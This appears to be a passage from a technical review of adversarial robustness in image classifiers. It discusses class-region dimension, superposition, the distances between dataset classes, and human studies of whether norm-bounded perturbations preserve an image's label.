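In the simulation with d = 3,072, the half-axes range from 6 to 30. The squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. At k = 3,072 the formula gives only 11, because the sphere leaves out the effect of the short axes. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, while an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.74. The simple model therefore shows that distance falls with dimension, but not that it falls far enough for the usual attacks to succeed.

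The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. Their robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 ranged from 0% to more than 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions with lower estimated dimension, although nobody had trained them to lower it. The squared distance from random noise to the point where the search stopped was around 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

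Most samples looked like noise, even for fairly robust networks. One network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and none of its samples were recognisable. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes with the lowest participation ratios (140, 133 and 80).

### Does high dimension cause vulnerability?

Much of the measured dimension comes from the sampling method. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below the true dimension because the sample is finite. The standard network's samples gave about 3,060. Each sample started as noise, and the search barely changed it before stopping. The estimate therefore mostly measures the dimension of the starting noise, and mainly shows that a tiny change to noise is enough to make the network confident.

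A robust network has smaller gradients, so the search moves the image further. The samples for one class all move towards the same kinds of pattern, which lowers their estimated dimension. The network's sensitivity can therefore explain both dimension and distance, without either causing the other. Both measurements also come from the same search.

Strictly speaking, these class regions all have the full 3,072 dimensions, for robust and non-robust networks alike. A network's probabilities change continuously, so an image with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of images that also pass the threshold. The two estimates measure how the samples spread, which can differ between regions of the same dimension.

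The comparison with people has a similar problem, because a person who sees a cat in a photograph still sees one after a small change to any pixel. The set of images that people would call cats therefore has 3,072 dimensions too. The figures of 10 to 20 describe a collection of photographs, which is only a small part of that set.

A region can also be full-dimensional without being easy to reach. The earlier classifier that only tests whether one pixel is above 0.5 divides the cube into two halves, each with a participation ratio of about 3,071, but an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 changes the classifier's output on only 6% of uniformly random images. A high-dimensional region doesn't have to fill most of the cube either. No image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the ten CIFAR-10 regions don't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the cube.

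The threshold also makes the search path longer for robust networks. When standard networks classify a test image correctly, they often assign its class a probability of at least 95%, while robust networks assign 60% to 70%. To reach a threshold of 0.9, the search on a robust network has to exceed the confidence that the network has in typical photographs. Salvatore and colleagues also had to add noise or momentum to the search for some of the more robust networks.

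They checked one part of the method by starting from natural images instead of noise. The distances to the truck region were slightly shorter and strongly correlated with the distances from noise. This supports using noise to compare distances, but it doesn't test the dimension estimates. Across the 18 networks, higher dimension was correlated with vulnerability. To show that it causes vulnerability, one would have to lower a region's dimension without also making the network less sensitive, and see whether robust accuracy rises.

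### Attacks on and off the image manifold

Researchers call Tanay and Griffin's thin sheet of natural images the image manifold. Salvatore and colleagues cite *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) among the works that place adversarial examples off this manifold. On this account, a network works well on the manifold but fails just outside it because its training included no examples from there. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell focus on the difference in dimension between the manifold and the space around it.

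The subspace formula gives an estimate of how much an attacker gains from leaving the manifold. Near an image, a 20-dimensional manifold is approximately a 20-dimensional subspace. If the network's gradient pointed in a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, an ℓ2 attack confined to that subspace would need about √(3072/20) ≈ 12 times the norm of an unrestricted attack. The smallest successful perturbation would therefore point almost entirely off the manifold. This factor is only a rough guide, because real gradients are not random and a step this long may leave the part of the manifold that is nearly flat.

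Attacks also exist on the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues cite *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) as evidence that the off-manifold account is incomplete. Simple examples include Gilmer and colleagues' attacks on concentric spheres, which never left the inner sphere, and the hidden-variable attacks in the linear model without noise.

If a network made no errors on natural images, no label-preserving perturbation that stays on the manifold could fool it, but it could still be arbitrarily fragile to perturbations that leave the manifold. The two accounts therefore describe different failures, which can occur in the same network.

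### Features that share directions

Recent work looks for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store information. A network often has to represent more features, such as "has wheels" or "has fur", than a layer has dimensions. It can do this by giving the features overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ (of length 1) and strength aᵢ, then reading out feature j gives

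$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from other features. It is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can choose a combination that makes it large.

Suppose each of four classes has one input that measures the evidence for it, and the correct class is the one with the largest input. A linear network with only two hidden units might represent classes 1 and 2 as perpendicular directions, with class 3 opposite class 1 and class 4 opposite class 2. Its scores for classes 1 and 2 are then x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2), these scores are 0.4 and 0.3, and the network correctly chooses class 1. Raising x₃ by 0.06 and lowering x₄ by 0.06 changes the scores to 0.34 and 0.36, so the network chooses class 2 even though x₁ is still the largest input.

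In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied larger versions of this task. Because their main model is linear, the best ℓ2 attack is a multiple of the difference between the two classes' effective weights, as in the earlier formula for several classes. Attacks found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, the group found no label-preserving attacks in 1,000 attempts.

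They also trained pairs of networks from different random starts. When the inputs were independent, the two networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one also worked on the other. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of the attacks transferred.

Overlap alone doesn't make an attack possible. If a network stores three classes in two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, each score is 1.5 times the class's own input minus half the sum of all three. The subtracted term is the same for every class, so the ranking is always correct and no label-preserving attack exists. Interference does harm only when it affects the classes unequally. Stevinson and colleagues note that two networks with the same amount of compression can have entirely different interference patterns.

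For images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10 with a two-unit layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other eight classes, with an average correlation of 0.89. With ten units, one per class, the correlation was only 0.16. Attacks still succeeded there, so interference between classes in the last layer can't explain every attack. The two-unit network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy against 89.3% for the ten-unit one. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

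They expect such attacks to lie off the image manifold, because natural images don't activate features in the combinations an attacker needs.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

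Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction on a real network, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, because they could not control superposition in it. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoders rebuilt activity more accurately for adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but activity that varied in fewer directions might also be easier to rebuild, even if its features overlapped just as much.

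## Whether norm balls on images preserve what the image shows

Robustness tests on images keep the original label for every image in the norm ball, even if the perturbation changes what the image shows. For a linear target, the condition t·δ = 0 excludes such perturbations, but nobody can write down the target rule for photographs. Evidence about whether a ball preserves what the image shows therefore comes from the distances between images and from people who look at the attacked images.

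### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet. The table gives the smallest distances they found:

| Images | Usual budget | Training image to training image | Half of that distance | Test image to training image |
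|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of training images that were duplicates or very noisy.

If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, an attack smaller than r leaves an image within r of its own class and more than r from every other class. A classifier that picks the nearest class therefore gets every attacked image right. In all four datasets, half the smallest distance between classes is larger than the usual attack budget, so a robust classifier exists for these images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in image classification.

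The same distances also limit the size of the perturbations a classifier can withstand. The midpoint between two images of different classes is half their distance from each, and a classifier can give it only one label, which must be wrong for at least one of the two images. On CIFAR-10, no classifier can withstand every attack on the training images once the budget exceeds 0.106, or about 27/255.

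The proof that a robust classifier exists does not show that training can find one. The classifier in the proof measures the distance to every image a class could contain, but a learner has only a sample of those images. A new photograph of a cat might be 0.22 from the nearest dog in the training data and 0.25 from the nearest cat. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest training image would label this cat a dog, even without an attack.

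A network that Yang and colleagues adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the best method's accuracy on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3%, but it didn't help every method. These figures come from a ten-step search for adversarial perturbations, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

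Robust learning can also need much more data than standard learning. According to *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020), for some well-separated data, the number of examples needed to learn a robust linear classifier grows in proportion to the dimension d, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy doesn't depend on d.

The measured distances are also limited because they only compare images that someone collected. The ball around a handwritten 3 may contain no other MNIST image and still contain a picture that anyone would read as a 5.

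### Digits that change inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues looked for such pictures. For each digit, their program shifted and rotated images of other digits slightly, picked the closest one and used it as a guide for the perturbation. It needed no classifier. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

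| Limit on the perturbation | Label changed, program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| Few changed pixels (26 on average in successful attacks) | 55% | not reported |

All forty people agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so the perturbations caused the changes.

The budget of 0.3 is below the 0.369 in the first table, so the classes are separated well enough for a classifier to keep the original label everywhere in the balls around the training digits. Its robust error on those digits would then be zero, but people would still call some of its labels wrong.

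This also happens with real defences. One network came with a proof that its accuracy on MNIST stays at or above 87% under any ℓ∞ attack of size 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered by up to that amount, the network's answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's label only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is still correct, because it measures accuracy against the original labels.

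An undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the digits whose label had changed at a budget of 0.3, while a network adversarially trained for that budget agreed on none. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained against budgets below 0.1 did worse on such digits than the undefended one.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) already defined invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the true class changes but the classifier's output doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues added the limit on perturbation size because, without one, any unaltered image of an 8 that a network mistakes for a 3 would count as an attack on every 3.

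MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the test set contains nothing like the altered digits, and ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. A network can also be robust by relying on the wrong feature. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps identify an 8 in MNIST, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so changing one by 0.4 rarely moves it across 0.5. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

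The exact robust errors that Tjeng and colleagues computed for MNIST at a budget of 0.4 have the same problem, because their solver can prove that a perturbation changes the network's answer but not that the digit still looks the same. The usual budgets for photographs are smaller. On CIFAR-10 the standard ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, and Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which perturbations about three times as large, 25/255, reliably misled people.

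### What people see in attacked CIFAR-10 images

The highest confirmed robust accuracy at 8/255 on the RobustBench ranking is 73.71%, achieved by a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a modified version of this network as the most robust, at 75.28%, but RobustBench lowers that figure to 73.10% because a stronger attack found more errors.

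*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims 76.63% for a network that makes random choices while it classifies. An attacker has to average over these choices, so the 76.63% comes from a different test than the 73.71% and isn't directly comparable to it.

Bartoldson and colleagues then examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which their network failed. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked versions correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower on these than on the originals.

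The group also had GPT-4 label the attacked images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong label, because the perturbation had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

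If people would label the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This figure is rough because it relies on three insiders and on an assumption about images they never labelled. It also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the network. An attack that targeted people might fool them more often.

The network's robust error is 26.29%, and the invalid images account for 7.27 percentage points of it. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing these images from the test, which raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. This correction may be too generous, because the judges assessed only the perturbation that the attack had found for each image, and another one might fool the network and leave the object recognisable. If the judges were right about which images are valid, at least 19.0% of the images have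 a label-preserving failure, so most of the measured error is genuine. The share could be the full 26.3%, or more if the search missed some attacks.

Label changes probably explain much less of an ordinary network's error, because a small, meaningless change is enough to fool it. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attacks on ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time to look, while attacks on robust networks could mislead people with unlimited time. As networks become more robust, more of their remaining errors may come from perturbations that change what the image shows.

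Bartoldson and colleagues also predict that more computing power won't raise robust accuracy much above 90%. They fitted formulas to the results of many training runs, and the limit of one formula is close to the human accuracy of 90.46%. The match may be partly luck, because another of their formulas gives a lowest achievable loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, and their conversion from loss to accuracy turns 0.52 into 87%.

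The human study concludes that perfect robustness at this budget is impossible, but its evidence only suggests that no classifier can score 100% and also agree with people. This is compatible with the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. If test images of different classes are as far from each other as they are from the training images, some classifier keeps the original label throughout every ball and scores 100%, but it would disagree with people about the invalid images.

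### Replacing the fixed ball

No single radius separates the perturbations that change what an image shows from those that don't. For example, an ℓ2 ball around the earlier goldfinch image small enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes harmless random noise of the same norm.

One alternative is to give each image its own budget, equal to the distance to the nearest image with a different label. For a linear target, this distance is the target's margin, |t·x|/‖t‖p*. An attack then exists when the model's margin is smaller than the target's:

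$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_{p^*}}<\frac{|t\cdot x|}{\|t\|_{p^*}}$$

The dual norm still shows whether an attack exists for each input, but the formula for the share of normally distributed inputs with an attack no longer applies, because that share now depends on both scores together.

Such a ball contains no label-changing perturbations, but it also excludes many perturbations that preserve the label. In the earlier example with w = (5, 1, 0) and t = (1, 1, 1), the input (0.2, 0, −0.1) would get an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.033, although a label-preserving attack exists at about 0.18. The input counts as safe only because it lies close to the target's boundary. Also, for photographs, nobody knows the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently.

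Another alternative is to keep one budget but measure size with a perceptual distance, which is meant to match how different two images look to people. One such distance compares the features that a function φ computes from each image. If φ multiplies the image by a matrix B, the permitted perturbations satisfy ‖Bδ‖2 ≤ ε. When B maps no nonzero perturbation to zero, they form an ellipsoid, and the earlier formula ε√(wᵀAw) gives the largest score change with A = (BᵀB)⁻¹. Otherwise the attacker can make some changes arbitrarily large without increasing the distance. If φ is a neural network, the permitted set can have a different shape around each image and may not be convex. There is then no general formula for the largest score change, even for a linear classifier, and φ may have adversarial examples of its own.

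Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always agrees with people's labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under such a distance, every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label, so one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image by its nearest example. In practice, a perceptual distance can only approximate this agreement.

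Fitting a perturbation limit based on visibility requires data on what people notice. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that asks people whether a photograph has been altered, at ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. But people can notice speckle on a photograph of a bird and still recognize the bird, so a limit based on visibility may be stricter than one based on whether people would label the image differently.

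A third approach defines the set with a generative model G, which turns hidden variables z into an image. The attacker changes z. If G is linear, with matrix F, the largest score change is ε‖Fᵀw‖p*, as in the hidden-variable model. If G is nonlinear, this formula is only a local approximation, with the derivatives of G at z in place of F.

Attacks of this kind can change an object's pose or the lighting, which would take a large perturbation in pixel space. But the set leaves out anything G can't produce, possibly including the pixel noise that made GoogLeNet misclassify the panda. A real photograph may not correspond exactly to any z. A large enough change in z also turns one object into another, so the attacker still needs a condition that preserves the label.

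Researchers can also ask people whether each kind of attack leaves the image's content recognisable, though this gives no formal guarantee. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a test that used photographs from ten ImageNet classes, covered with geometric masks. Six people labelled 25 images at each difficulty level, and their average accuracy stayed above 93%, so the masks had left the objects recognisable. *SCOOTER* (2025) presents a framework for having people evaluate attacks that have no norm limit.

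Human labels can be used in training too. For *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), ten people labelled 500 altered digits, and the most common answer for each became its new label. People can confirm that a particular attack preserves the label, but they can't inspect every image in a ball to show that no label-preserving attack exists.
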